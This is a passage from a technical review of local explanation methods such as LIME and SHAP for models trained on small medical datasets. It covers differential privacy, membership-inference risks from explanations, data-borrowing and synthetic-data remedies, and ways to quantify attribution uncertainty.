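Suppose a hospital wants to publish the mean age of its patients for use in a SHAP background. If ages span R years, replacing one of n records can move the mean by at most R/n. Adding Laplace noise with scale R/(nε) to the mean hides that change, with δ = 0. The table uses R = 100 and ε = 1. Its last column gives the sampling error of the mean if ages have a standard deviation of 20 years.

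| Records | Scale of the noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 500 | 0.2 years | 0.28 years | 0.9 years |
| 5,000 | 0.02 years | 0.03 years | 0.28 years |

The noise added for privacy shrinks in proportion to the number of records, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. The noise is as large as the sampling error with 50 records, but with 5,000 it adds almost nothing to an error that is already small.

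A background needs more than one mean. If the hospital publishes ten under the same total guarantee, each gets an ε of 0.1, and the scale of the noise for age rises to 20 years with 50 records and 0.2 years with 5,000. Keeping the data apart also increases the noise. If ten hospitals with 50 patients each publish only a mean age, each adding noise at an ε of 1, the noise in the average of the ten has a standard deviation of about 0.9 years. A trusted party holding all 500 records could give the same protection with a standard deviation of 0.28 years.

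Adding noise to every record is even more damaging. Ducange and colleagues also tried building a shared background this way, scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 and adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every value. At ε = 1, the explanations were often less accurate than those from random backgrounds. Noise of that size pushes at least 61% of values outside the feature's range, so with five features, fewer than 1% of records stay within range on all of them. SHAP then evaluates the model almost entirely at points unsupported by the training data.

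At ε = 10, the explanations were about as accurate as those from cluster centres, but the privacy protection was weak. The guarantee applies to each feature separately, so ε is 50 for a record with five features.

### Private explanations in sparse regions

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, built the noise into the explanation itself. Their method resembles LIME, but it fits the linear formula to real records, which it weights by their closeness to the patient. It finds the coefficients in many small steps and adds noise at each one. With d features and m records, and ignoring a slowly growing logarithm, their bound on the extra error is proportional to

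√d / (mε)

The bound for a hospital with 500 records is 100 times larger than for one with 50,000. The smallest test dataset had 12,156 records, so the experiments do not show how the method performs on a typical clinical cohort.

Every new explanation also uses up some of the hospital's privacy budget, the total ε it is willing to allow. Patel and colleagues use less of the budget by reusing explanations they have already released. If a new patient is very similar to an earlier one, she gets the same explanation, which uses none of the budget. Otherwise, the search starts from the earlier explanation that seems to fit her best and usually takes fewer steps.

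Patients who resemble few others benefit less. Using a census dataset of about 1.5 million people, Patel and colleagues explained predictions for groups of 800 people drawn from its densest cluster, from the whole dataset, or from different clusters. The scattered groups used more of the privacy budget than the dense ones. The records available for fitting stayed the same, so the experiment shows the effect of having few similar earlier explanations, not few similar records. An unusual patient in a small hospital would often lack both.

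Reuse also saves little at first. In runs of 1,500 explanations, the method used most of its budget on roughly the first 100, so a clinic that explains only 100 predictions would benefit little.

### Explaining privately trained models

Developers can instead make the training private, usually with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can change the weights at each training step and then adds noise. The resulting model may predict less well and may rely on different features, and either change can make its explanations worse.

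Patel and colleagues trained networks on 35,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. Test accuracy was 83.6% without privacy protection, 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5. The explanations differed from those of the ordinary model much more at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 10. At 52% accuracy, the model is almost guessing, so a meaningless explanation may describe it accurately.

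Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, found that explanations could differ greatly even when accuracy held up. They trained three types of network with differential privacy (ε from 0.4 to 10) to recognise pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and compared the explanations with those from ordinary networks. For Integrated Gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, more than 45% of the attributions had the opposite sign, close to the 50% expected from random signs. For the other three methods, the average rank correlation never exceeded 0.32.

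Some of this difference may come from the networks' random starting weights rather than from privacy, since Woerl and colleagues found that changing those weights also changes gradient explanations. Comparing two ordinary networks with different starting weights would show how large this effect is. Manna and Sett also report nearly equal accuracy in almost all cases, yet in about 30% of cases the private and ordinary networks agreed on no more than half of the images. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two networks that are each right on 95% of images, for example, must agree on at least 90%.

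Other results are more encouraging. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that private training hardly changed the distance between counterfactuals and the original record. This is compatible with Manna and Sett's result, because two counterfactuals can be equally far from a record but change different features. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026), the features in private and ordinary explanations overlapped more as the number of trees increased. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Manna and Sett varied the number of training records, so the argument that private training does the most harm when datasets are small rests mainly on the mathematics of the noise.

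### How explanations reveal training records

An explanation can expose the people whose records it depends on. Suppose hospital A's SHAP background contains 50 patients with a mean age of 40, and the hospital adds a 100-year-old woman. The mean rises to 41.2, and the age attribution for the 60-year-old patient falls from 0.400 to 0.376. Anyone who sees both explanations and knows the model's weight and the number of records can calculate the new patient's age. With 5,000 records, the same woman would change the attribution by only 0.0002. In the small hospital, adding a 42-year-old instead would change it by only 0.0008, so an unusual patient is much easier to detect.

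A common test of leakage is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whose records were in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, gave the attacker a set of records, half of them from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker measures how much the gradient attributions for a record vary across its features. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model's output changes less around them. The attacker therefore classifies records with low variance as members.

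| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census) | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only on models that fitted their training data much better than new data, although the image results show that overfitting alone is not enough. The number of features also matters. The Texas model had 6,170 features and 10,000 training records, while the model for diabetic patients had 127 features and 5,000 records. In simulations with 10,000 training records, gradients revealed almost nothing about membership when the data had up to about 100 features, but they did reveal membership when it had between 1,000 and 10,000. Scarce training data can therefore make explanations less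 reliable and also more likely to reveal which records were used for training.

Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who could also see the model's predicted probabilities. The extra privacy risk from an explanation is clearest when a hospital releases it with only a diagnosis.

Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the perturbed points, which lie away from the training data, and suggest that the explanations may seem safe because they are flawed. The LIME experiments used only 1,000 training records, and on the purchase data the gradient attack also failed at that size. The Texas data give better evidence, because the LIME attack failed there even though the gradient attack still worked.

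Explanations that show real records are the most revealing. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that most influenced it. A training record is often among the most influential for its own prediction, so an attacker who submits it may get it back. With high-dimensional data, they could reconstruct almost the whole training set. Records from minorities were at high risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model. Using real patients' records as explanations avoids points that the data doesn't support, but in a small clinic it may mean showing one patient's record to another.

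*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) introduced two attacks on feature attributions that were significantly more successful than earlier ones, especially at confidently identifying particular training records. *Explanations Leak* found that counterfactuals also make membership inference much more successful. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that infer a person's race or gender from an explanation, or reconstruct the input from its Shapley values.

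Private training protects against only some of these attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, points out that if a model was trained with differential privacy, an explanation computed only from that model cannot weaken the guarantee. But SHAP also uses background records, which need their own protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover the new patient whose prediction the hospital is explaining, because she was not in the training data.

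A hospital can protect a patient's privacy by adding noise to the explanation itself. However, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that the patient would then get a different explanation each time she asked. Averaging many of these explanations would make the result more stable but gradually remove the privacy protection.

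## Remedies that borrow or generate data

Many of LIME's perturbed points describe patients unlike anyone in the training data, so researchers have tried replacing them with real records or more realistic synthetic ones. Some of these remedies add information from outside the hospital's dataset. Others reuse the hospital's own records, which can make an explanation more stable but adds no information about patients the hospital has never seen.

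### Real neighbours instead of random ones

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, removed the randomness from LIME by using training records as the neighbourhood. Their method, D-LIME, has three steps:

1. It sorts the training records into clusters. Each record starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It stops where the gap between successive merges is widest.
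2. It finds the training record nearest to the patient and takes that record's whole cluster.
3. It queries the model on every record in the cluster and fits a linear formula to the scores.

Zafar and Khan tested D-LIME on three medical datasets with 699, 583 and 80 usable records. They explained one random patient from each dataset ten times and compared the features in the ten explanations. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) was between 9% and 58% for LIME, depending on the dataset and the model, and always zero for D-LIME.

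The zero follows from D-LIME's design, which has no random step, so the same dataset always gives the same explanation, whether or not it is correct. Zafar and Khan acknowledge in a later paper that fixing LIME's random seed would also remove the variation, but object that the points LIME generates can still differ greatly from real data.

D-LIME also needs enough records in each cluster. In all three datasets, its rule chose two clusters, so the "local" neighbourhood was a large part of the data. The smallest dataset had 64 training records, so at least one cluster had 32 or fewer to fit a formula with about 20 coefficients. If the curvature that a linear formula misses behaves like random scatter, a fit to 32 records would have about three times the squared error on new patients of a fit to unlimited records, while a fit to 320 would have only about 7% more. Dividing the 64 records into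 four clusters would make the explanation more local, but the average cluster would have fewer records than coefficients.

A different sample of patients would produce different clusters, and rerunning D-LIME on the same sample cannot show how much this matters. Zafar and Khan warn that dataset size may affect the clusters and therefore the accuracy of the explanations.

*Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021) extended the tests to 12 datasets and compared each explanation with the coefficients of a logistic regression. D-LIME, or a version of it that fits trees, matched or beat LIME on almost all the datasets. But the predictions being explained came from a random forest or neural network, not from the logistic regression. A linear fit to a large cluster will tend to resemble a linear model of the whole dataset, whether or not it resembles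 the model that made the prediction.

K-LIME, an earlier method that *MeLIME* (2020) describes, also fits a linear formula to each cluster, but it chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest R², the share of variation the formulas explain. This is risky for a small dataset if it fits and scores the formulas on the same records, because the smallest clusters can look the best just by fitting noise. With ten features, a linear formula explains, on average, half the variation in 21 records of pure noise and all the variation in 11 such records.

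### Weighting synthetic points with an autoencoder

Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) object in *ALIME* to using training records at all. A model may have memorised them, so its scores on those records may not show how it would score new patients. This objection is stronger for small datasets, which models memorise more easily.

ALIME keeps LIME's random points but weights them differently. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The autoencoder is trained on the black-box model's training records, with a little noise added. ALIME then generates a large set of random points, compresses them along with the patient's record, and keeps the points whose compressed forms are closest to hers, giving the most weight to the closest.

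Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on medical datasets of 699, 583 and 155 records. ALIME's linear formulas fitted the model better, and their coefficients varied less over ten runs. Part of the better fit may come from ALIME discarding distant points, since default LIME keeps points from across the whole range of the data.

They varied the number of generated points but not the number of patients. In the smallest dataset, the autoencoder had only about 108 training records from which to learn how 20 features relate. Raza and colleagues warn that with so few records, an autoencoder may learn unreliable patterns and so assign unreliable weights.

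The autoencoder also leaves the points unchanged. A record of a pregnant man can still appear in the neighbourhood, and its weight depends on how the autoencoder compresses a kind of record it never saw in training. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) replaces ALIME's linear formula with a decision tree and reports better stability and fidelity. A tree can capture interactions that a linear formula misses, but this change adds no information about patients either.

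### Borrowing real patients from a larger dataset

ITL-LIME, the method that Raza and colleagues proposed, does add outside information. It explains a model trained on a small target dataset with the help of records from a larger, related source dataset:

1. It divides the source records into clusters with K-medoids, which places a real record at the centre of each cluster.
2. It finds the nearest centre with the same label as the patient, such as diabetic, and takes the records in that cluster.
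3. It adds the patient's nearest neighbours from the target dataset.
4. It trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each record into a list of numbers, on the combined set. Training makes a corrupted copy of each record by replacing 60% of its features with values drawn from the data. The encoder learns to place each record close to its own copy and far from other records, an approach known as contrastive learning.
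5. It gives each record the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the patient in the encoder's output and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
6. It queries the target model on all these records and fits a weighted linear formula to the scores, with a penalty on complexity.

A new patient's diagnosis is not yet known, so a hospital would have to use the model's prediction as the label in step 2.

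Raza and colleagues divided two public datasets by region. For diabetes, the source was 96,738 patients from the mainland United States, and the targets were 763 from the Virgin Islands and 523 from Guam. For student depression, the source was 11,440 students from western India, and the targets were 650 from the east and 625 from the south.

They trained a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network on each target, and explained 40 random inputs from each. They compared ITL-LIME with six other methods: LIME, D-LIME, ALIME, BayLIME, S-LIME and US-LIME, which concentrates its perturbed points near the patient and the model's decision boundary. The table shows fidelity, measured by F1.

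| Target | Model | LIME | Best of the other five | ITL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Islands | SVM | 0.61 | 0.66 (D-LIME) | 0.69 |
| Virgin Islands | Network | 0.57 | 0.67 (D-LIME) | 0.68 |
| Guam | SVM | 0.58 | 0.65 (D-LIME) | 0.70 |
| Guam | Network | 0.56 | 0.65 (BayLIME) | 0.66 |
| East India | SVM | 0.74 | 0.84 (US-LIME) | 0.88 |
| East India | Network | 0.75 | 0.84 (ALIME) | 0.90 |
| South India | SVM | 0.81 | 0.85 (D-LIME) | 0.89 |
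| South India | Network | 0.77 | 0.84 (D-LIME) | 0.87 |

ITL-LIME scored highest every time. Its average lead was 0.11 over LIME but only 0.04 over the best alternative. For the Guam network, it led BayLIME by 0.009. Raza and colleagues report a spread of 0.075 for ITL-LIME's score there. If this is the standard deviation over the 40 patients, the standard error of ITL-LIME's mean score is about 0.012, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

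It is also unclear which points they used to calculate these scores. If they scored each method on its own neighbourhood, LIME had to match the model on perturbed points from across the data, while ITL-LIME had to match it only on real records. Their comparison with true labels avoids this problem because it uses the same real test records for every method. ITL-LIME scored highest there too, beating LIME by 0.03 to 0.10.

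### How much follows from reusing fixed records

ITL-LIME identified the same three most important features for each input in all five runs, which is a perfect stability score. D-LIME also had a perfect score in all eight settings, and BayLIME had a perfect score in six of them. Perfect stability therefore does not require borrowed records, and D-LIME achieves it just by using the same records every time.

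ITL-LIME has random steps, since K-medoids starts from random centres and the encoder's training uses random corruption. If Raza and colleagues repeated these steps in every run, the perfect score shows that this randomness hardly affects the top three features. But if they kept the clusters and encoder fixed, the design guaranteed the score.

ITL-LIME was also the most robust method, with local Lipschitz estimates of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.75 to 0.92 for D-LIME and 0.88 to 1.28 for LIME (lower is better). These estimates depend on the size of the coefficients as well as how much they vary, so halving every coefficient would halve them. A stronger penalty on the linear formula could have a similar effect.

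### What the borrowed records contribute

Raza and colleagues removed parts of ITL-LIME and tested it on two of the targets to see which parts mattered. The table gives the F1 scores, with LIME and D-LIME for comparison.

| Method | Guam, SVM | Guam, network | East India, SVM | East India, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| D-LIME | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ITL-LIME without source records | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
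| ITL-LIME without the encoder | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Full ITL-LIME | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Without the source records, ITL-LIME did slightly worse than D-LIME in all four settings, so its advantage over D-LIME seems to depend on borrowing. But D-LIME, using only the target's own records, achieved about three fifths of ITL-LIME's average gain over LIME across all eight settings.

The experiment does not show whether the borrowed records help because they resemble the patient or simply because they add data. Borrowing the same number of records at random from the source would test this.

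The results also depend on the settings. For the East India network, F1 was 0.90 with 15 source clusters, 0.82 with 11, 0.77 with 21 and 0.75 with 25, at which point ITL-LIME did no better than ordinary LIME. Raza and colleagues chose 15 by analysing the source data alone, which is fair, but they chose the ratio of source records to target neighbours through "experimental trials". If those trials used the same 40 inputs as the final comparison, the published scores are probably too favourable.

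The neighbourhood sizes are hard to reconcile with the described method. With 15 clusters, the mainland diabetes data average about 6,400 records per cluster. Under the recommended ratios, a cluster of that size needs at least half as many target neighbours, or 3,200, but the two diabetes targets have only 763 and 523 records in total. Either the researchers borrowed only part of each cluster, or the clusters they used were much smaller than average.

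Raza and colleagues never varied the size of a target dataset, so their experiments do not show whether borrowing helps more when data are scarcer. ITL-LIME's average gain over LIME was 0.11 for Guam and 0.10 for the larger Virgin Islands dataset, but the two datasets also differed in their patients. A direct test would draw samples of 50, 100, 200 and 400 records from the Virgin Islands data, retrain the model on each, and measure the gain at each size.

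### What a hospital needs in order to borrow

ITL-LIME requires the source and target to have the same features and labels. A hospital that records a laboratory value missing from the source would have to drop that value or fill it in for the source records. The hospital also needs access to the source's individual records, which privacy rules may prevent.

Even when the source records are available, they do not constrain the target model, because it never trained on them. If a mainland patient has a combination of age, BMI and blood glucose that nobody in the Guam data has, the Guam model must extrapolate to score that patient. ITL-LIME then fits its formula to the extrapolated score, just as LIME does with a perturbed point, even though the patient is real. Because the method uses the target model's scores for these patients, their actual outcomes barely affect the explanation.

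A hospital with access to 96,738 labelled records could also use them to train its model. This would address the uncertainty about the model as well as the empty neighbourhood, if diabetes follows similar patterns in both places. Raza and colleagues did not compare ITL-LIME with this approach. ITL-LIME makes more sense when the hospital has to explain a model it cannot replace.

### Generating neighbours from the same records

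A hospital with no outside data to borrow can train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the hospital's records and produces new ones. *VAE-LIME* (2020) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a random code and can turn new random codes into new records. The paper applies the method to a model that predicts the temperature of hot metal from a blast furnace. LIME's linear formula fitted that model significantly better on the generated points than on LIME's usual random ones.

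*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) generates points around each test input with CTGAN, a pair of neural networks designed for tabular data. One network produces records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If the networks train only on records near the test input, they have even fewer examples than a generator trained on the whole dataset.

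These generators can capture relationships that LIME ignores, such as insulin rising with glucose. With a large dataset, this may prevent many impossible records. But a generator trained only on the hospital's patients adds no information about other patients, however many records it produces.

Suppose a hospital estimates the mean and spread of glucose from 50 patients and uses them to generate 100,000 synthetic patients. If the standard deviation is 30, the real patients' mean has a standard error of 4.2. The synthetic patients' mean has almost the same error, because the generator reproduces the mean it learned. An analyst who treated the synthetic patients as real would calculate a standard error of 0.09, about 45 times too small. If the model's weight on glucose is 0.004, the glucose attribution would still have an error of 0.017 from the background, though it would appear almost exact.

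A generator can still improve an explanation if its assumptions about the data are right, because they smooth out some of the random variation in a small sample. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) introduced VAEAC, a flexible generator for conditional Shapley values. During training, it hides random sets of features and learns to generate them from the rest, so one network works for every subset of features.

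Olsen and Christensen compared several estimators, including VAEAC, a flexible generator. On the diabetes dataset, with 332 training records, VAEAC scored 0.128 and the normal distribution 0.127 (lower is better). On the abalone dataset, with 3,133 training records, VAEAC scored 1.18 and the normal distribution 1.35. VAEAC was clearly better only on the larger dataset, though the abalone measurements are also much more strongly correlated.

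*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) generates counterfactuals with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records in small steps. The study tested this method on four popular tabular datasets. With few training records, a diffusion model, like a density estimate, has little basis for distinguishing a rare combination of features from an impossible one.

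### Pretrained models as outside information

A pretrained model can add knowledge from outside the hospital without access to another hospital's records. TabPFN, which Olsen and Christensen used to estimate conditional Shapley values, supplies general assumptions about how features in a table relate to one another, not knowledge of diabetes. A version they tried with additional training on real datasets scored the same 0.125 on the diabetes data.

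Knowledge from pretraining helps only if the new task resembles the pretraining. Olsen and Christensen tried giving TabPFN the full diabetes dataset with the unknown features marked as missing, instead of a separate regression for each subset. One variant scored 0.449, much worse than the 0.196 from assuming that the features are independent. Olsen and Christensen suggest that the pretraining data contained too few tables with entire columns missing.

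Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, went further and trained a network to produce attributions without querying the model being explained. They generated artificial datasets from random causal graphs, trained a small neural network on each, and calculated that network's SHAP values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict those values from only the records and the small network's predictions.

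In tests on 11 real datasets, with a random forest as the model, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's attributions and the true SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. TabPFN, trained to predict SHAP values from ten worked examples, did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets. With two examples, TabPFN's correlations were between −0.12 and 0.19, which does not support the claim in the ExplainerPFN paper's abstract that two examples are enough for high fidelity.

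ExplainerPFN cannot always be faithful to the model, because two models can make the same predictions but use the features differently. If it received only the two records and predictions from the earlier glucose and insulin example, it would give both models the same explanation.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich recognise this and aim for an explanation that is true to the data instead. But where the data cannot separate glucose from insulin, the attributions depend on the artificial datasets used to train ExplainerPFN, which have no connection with either variable. A hospital that can query its own model would do better to run SHAP. ExplainerPFN is more useful to someone without that access, such as an auditor, although it often misjudges the size of attributions and does worse with many features.

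Language models may contain more information about the subject itself. *LIME-LLM* (2026) explains text classifiers by having a language model rewrite parts of a sentence, so the neighbours are fluent text instead of sentences with words missing. Its AUC was 34% to 135% higher than LIME's, depending on the task. Some of this improvement reflects LIME's poor performance. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a 135% gain means LIME scored at most 0.43 on that task, which is worse than guessing.

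A language model has probably learned from its training text that men do not become pregnant, which a hospital's 60 records could not establish. It is much less likely to have learned how insulin varies with BMI among that hospital's patients. *LIME-LLM* covers only text, so it does not test either kind of knowledge on medical tables.

### Oversampling rare cases

When a disease is rare, analysts often balance the training data before fitting a model. SMOTE, a common method, creates synthetic cases by picking a real case x and one of its nearest neighbours x′ among the other cases, then placing a new case at a random point between them:

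x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn between 0 and 1

Suppose 22 of a hospital's 500 patients have the disease. SMOTE with five neighbours per case can create any number of new cases, but they all lie on at most 110 lines (22 × 5) between those 22 patients. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2023) cites earlier work in which SMOTE preserved the correlations between features. This is reassuring if the original correlations are accurate, but among 22 cases, two unrelated features typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, by chance, and SMOTE tends to preserve that too.

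*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of two models trained on the German Credit dataset, one with SMOTE and one without. The two rankings of 48 features had a correlation of 0.96, and the most important features kept their order and roughly their importance. SMOTE changed the ranking so little that it can't have harmed or corrected it much. The test covers one dataset, in which 30% of applicants are bad risks, so it is weak evidence about a disease with only 22 cases.

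The same study found that resampling damaged calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. The damage was mild with SMOTE, but with undersampling, which discards records from the larger class, it grew sharply as imbalance increased. The hospital with 22 cases would keep only 44 of its 500 records. Balancing the classes this way would also multiply the predicted odds of disease by about 22, so a patient with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of about 53%, and SHAP would divide that inflated risk among the patient's features.

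Analysts can also balance SHAP's background dataset without changing the model. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends equal numbers of each class in both the background and the set of patients being explained. On a clinical dataset, this reduced artefacts in the summary plots, and the top-ranked variables separated the classes better.

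However, balancing the background changes what each patient is compared with. Suppose a model gives the 22 cases an average risk of 0.40 and everyone else 0.03. The average over all patients is 0.046, so the attributions for a patient with a risk of 0.05 add up to almost zero. With a balanced background, the average is 0.215 and her attributions add up to −0.165, because she is now compared with a group in which half the patients are ill. A balanced background of 100 records would also have to use each of the 22 cases more than twice, on average.

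### Training on synthetic patients

A hospital may also train the model itself on synthetic patients, to enlarge a small dataset or to avoid sharing real records. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) proposes checking such data by training one model on real records and another on synthetic ones, then comparing their SHAP rankings. Their similarity is measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a score also used to evaluate search results, which should be close to 1 for a good synthetic dataset.

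nDCG can be high even when the synthetic and real data rank features very differently. The usual formula divides the importance of the feature in position i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by its highest possible value. If three features have importances of 3, 2 and 1 and the synthetic data reverse their order, the score is still 0.79. Even a perfect score would show only that the synthetic data reproduce the ranking from the real sample, which may be wrong if the sample is small.

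Synthetic training data can also determine feature weights that the real data do not. In the two-patient example, the real data determine only that the weights on glucose and insulin sum to 0.4. Suppose a generator makes thousands of copies of the two patients and adds a little independent noise to each feature. A linear model trained on the copies has a unique solution, with a weight of about 0.2 on each feature. If the generator adds twice as much noise to insulin as to glucose, the weights become about 0.32 for glucose and 0.08 for insulin. Every training run would give the same explanation, but the split between glucose and insulin would depend entirely on the generator's noise settings.

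## Remedies that measure uncertainty, withhold explanations or simplify the model

A hospital that cannot collect more records can still measure how uncertain an explanation is, withhold the least reliable explanations, or choose a model with less to estimate. Many uncertainty methods measure only Monte Carlo error, so they can make an explanation look precise even when a different set of training patients would have reversed it.

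### Splitting the variance of an attribution

The law of total variance splits the variance of an attribution φ̂ into two parts:

Var(φ̂) = E[Var(φ̂ | D)] + Var(E[φ̂ | D])

Here D is the training data and the model trained on it. The first term is the Monte Carlo variance, which comes from the random queries. The second is the training-sample variance, which here also includes randomness in training, such as the starting weights.

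Suppose one patient's glucose attribution has a Monte Carlo standard deviation of 0.02 with 500 queries, and a training-sample standard deviation of 0.06.

| | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo variance | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| Training-sample variance | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 95% interval, Monte Carlo error only | ±0.039 | ±0.012 |
| 95% interval, both errors | ±0.124 | ±0.118 |

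Increasing the number of queries from 500 to 5,000 shrinks the Monte Carlo interval by two thirds, but the full interval by only 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, the share of Monte Carlo intervals that contain the average attribution over all training samples falls from 46% to 16%. Running more queries therefore makes the Monte Carlo interval more misleading for anyone who interprets it as describing the disease.

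An analyst can estimate both terms by training several models on different samples and explaining each model several times. Hwang and colleagues used a similar design to compare retraining with rerunning SHAP, but they changed the random seeds and kept the same patients.

### Deciding how many queries are enough

LIME can keep an explanation short by selecting features one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature most correlated with what the selected features don't yet explain. If two features have nearly equal correlations, the random queries determine which one it picks.

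Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, added a test at each step. If the two leading features have correlations c₁ and c₂ after n queries, S-LIME accepts the first only if

c₁ − c₂ > z √(2s²/n)

where s² is the variance that one query contributes to the difference, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current queries and a repeat set. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many queries would make it significant and starts again. For example, if the lead after 1,000 queries corresponds to a z of only 0.5, it needs about 10,800 (1,000 × (1.645/0.5)²).

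Zhou and colleagues compared LIME with S-LIME on a random forest trained on breast cancer data and a neural network that predicts sepsis. Over 20 runs for one breast cancer patient, the average Jaccard overlap of the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. For two sepsis patients, S-LIME raised the overlap from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. But LIME used 1,000 queries, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. Giving LIME more queries would probably have achieved part of the gain.

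Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, instead give each attribution an interval. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the model's score at each perturbed point as a linear formula plus a random error:

y = φ·z + e, with e ~ N(0, σ²/π)

Here z is the perturbed point, π is its weight and φ holds the attributions. Bayesian regression gives a range of plausible values for each attribution. The central values match those from LIME or Kernel SHAP with the same weights. A separate estimate of the error e measures how badly a linear formula fits the model near the patient, which an interval for φ alone would not show.

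The method also predicts how many queries an interval of a given size will need. If W is the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval, the total is about

4s² / (π̄ (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the average squared misfit and π̄ the average weight. With s² = 0.04 and π̄ = 0.5, a W of 0.02 takes about 3,100 queries.

Slack and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals from 100 queries contained the value estimated from 10,000 queries. BayesLIME's intervals did so 95.5% of the time on the COMPAS recidivism data and 96.9% on German Credit. BayesSHAP's intervals did so 87.9% and 89.6% of the time, so they were somewhat too narrow.

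Doctors may care more about which features rank highest than about their exact attributions. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether the top-ranked feature really has a larger attribution than all the others. If it passes, they test the second feature against those ranked below it, and continue until a test fails. The ranks verified by then are all correct with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the analyst accepts.

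The tests covered 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with SHAP rerun 50 times on each input. The error rate never exceeded α. However, for more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, the tests could not verify even the top feature at α = 0.05, and the median number of verified ranks was one. A ranked list of five features would have been misleading for most of these applicants.

Goldwasser and Hooker also provide algorithms that keep sampling until they verify the ranking. Suppose glucose has an attribution of 0.10 and insulin 0.09, and the individual contributions that SHAP averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature. Their formula requires about 770 samples per feature to settle the order. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would require about 77,000.

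### Precise explanations of a model that could have been different

None of these tests or intervals measures how attributions would change if the model were retrained on a different sample. In the glucose and insulin example, suppose glucose's attribution exceeds insulin's by an average of 0.01 across training samples, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The 770 samples would establish that glucose ranks first in the hospital's model, but insulin would rank first in 43% of models trained on other training samples.

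In the more extreme two-patient example, the model gave glucose a weight of 0.4 or −0.1, depending on its starting weights. With enough queries, BayesLIME would produce a very narrow interval around whichever weight the model had learned, because a linear formula fits a linear model exactly.

Zhou and colleagues say that they control only the variance from sampling queries, and they attribute variability in the black-box model to practitioners' design choices. In a small hospital, the model also depends on which patients happened to come. Slack and colleagues' German Credit results show the same limitation. Their random forest was 72.5% accurate on a dataset in which 70% of applicants are good risks, so predicting "good" for everyone would do almost as well. Their intervals were well calibrated even though the model had learned little about credit risk.

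Goldwasser and Hooker's tests can also verify global rankings, which average over many patients. The error then includes variation from which patients happen to be explained, so having more records reduces it. The tests still don't measure how the model would change if it had been trained on different patients.

### When BayLIME's prior is wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, make LIME steadier by combining its coefficients with prior estimates. For a single feature, the result is a weighted average:

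β = [λ/(λ + k)] × prior + [k/(λ + k)] × LIME's estimate

Here k is the effective number of queries, adjusted for their weights and precision, and λ is the number of queries the prior is worth. The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from tests of the model. It is useful when queries are slow. In one of the paper's image examples, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 queries, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different explanations.

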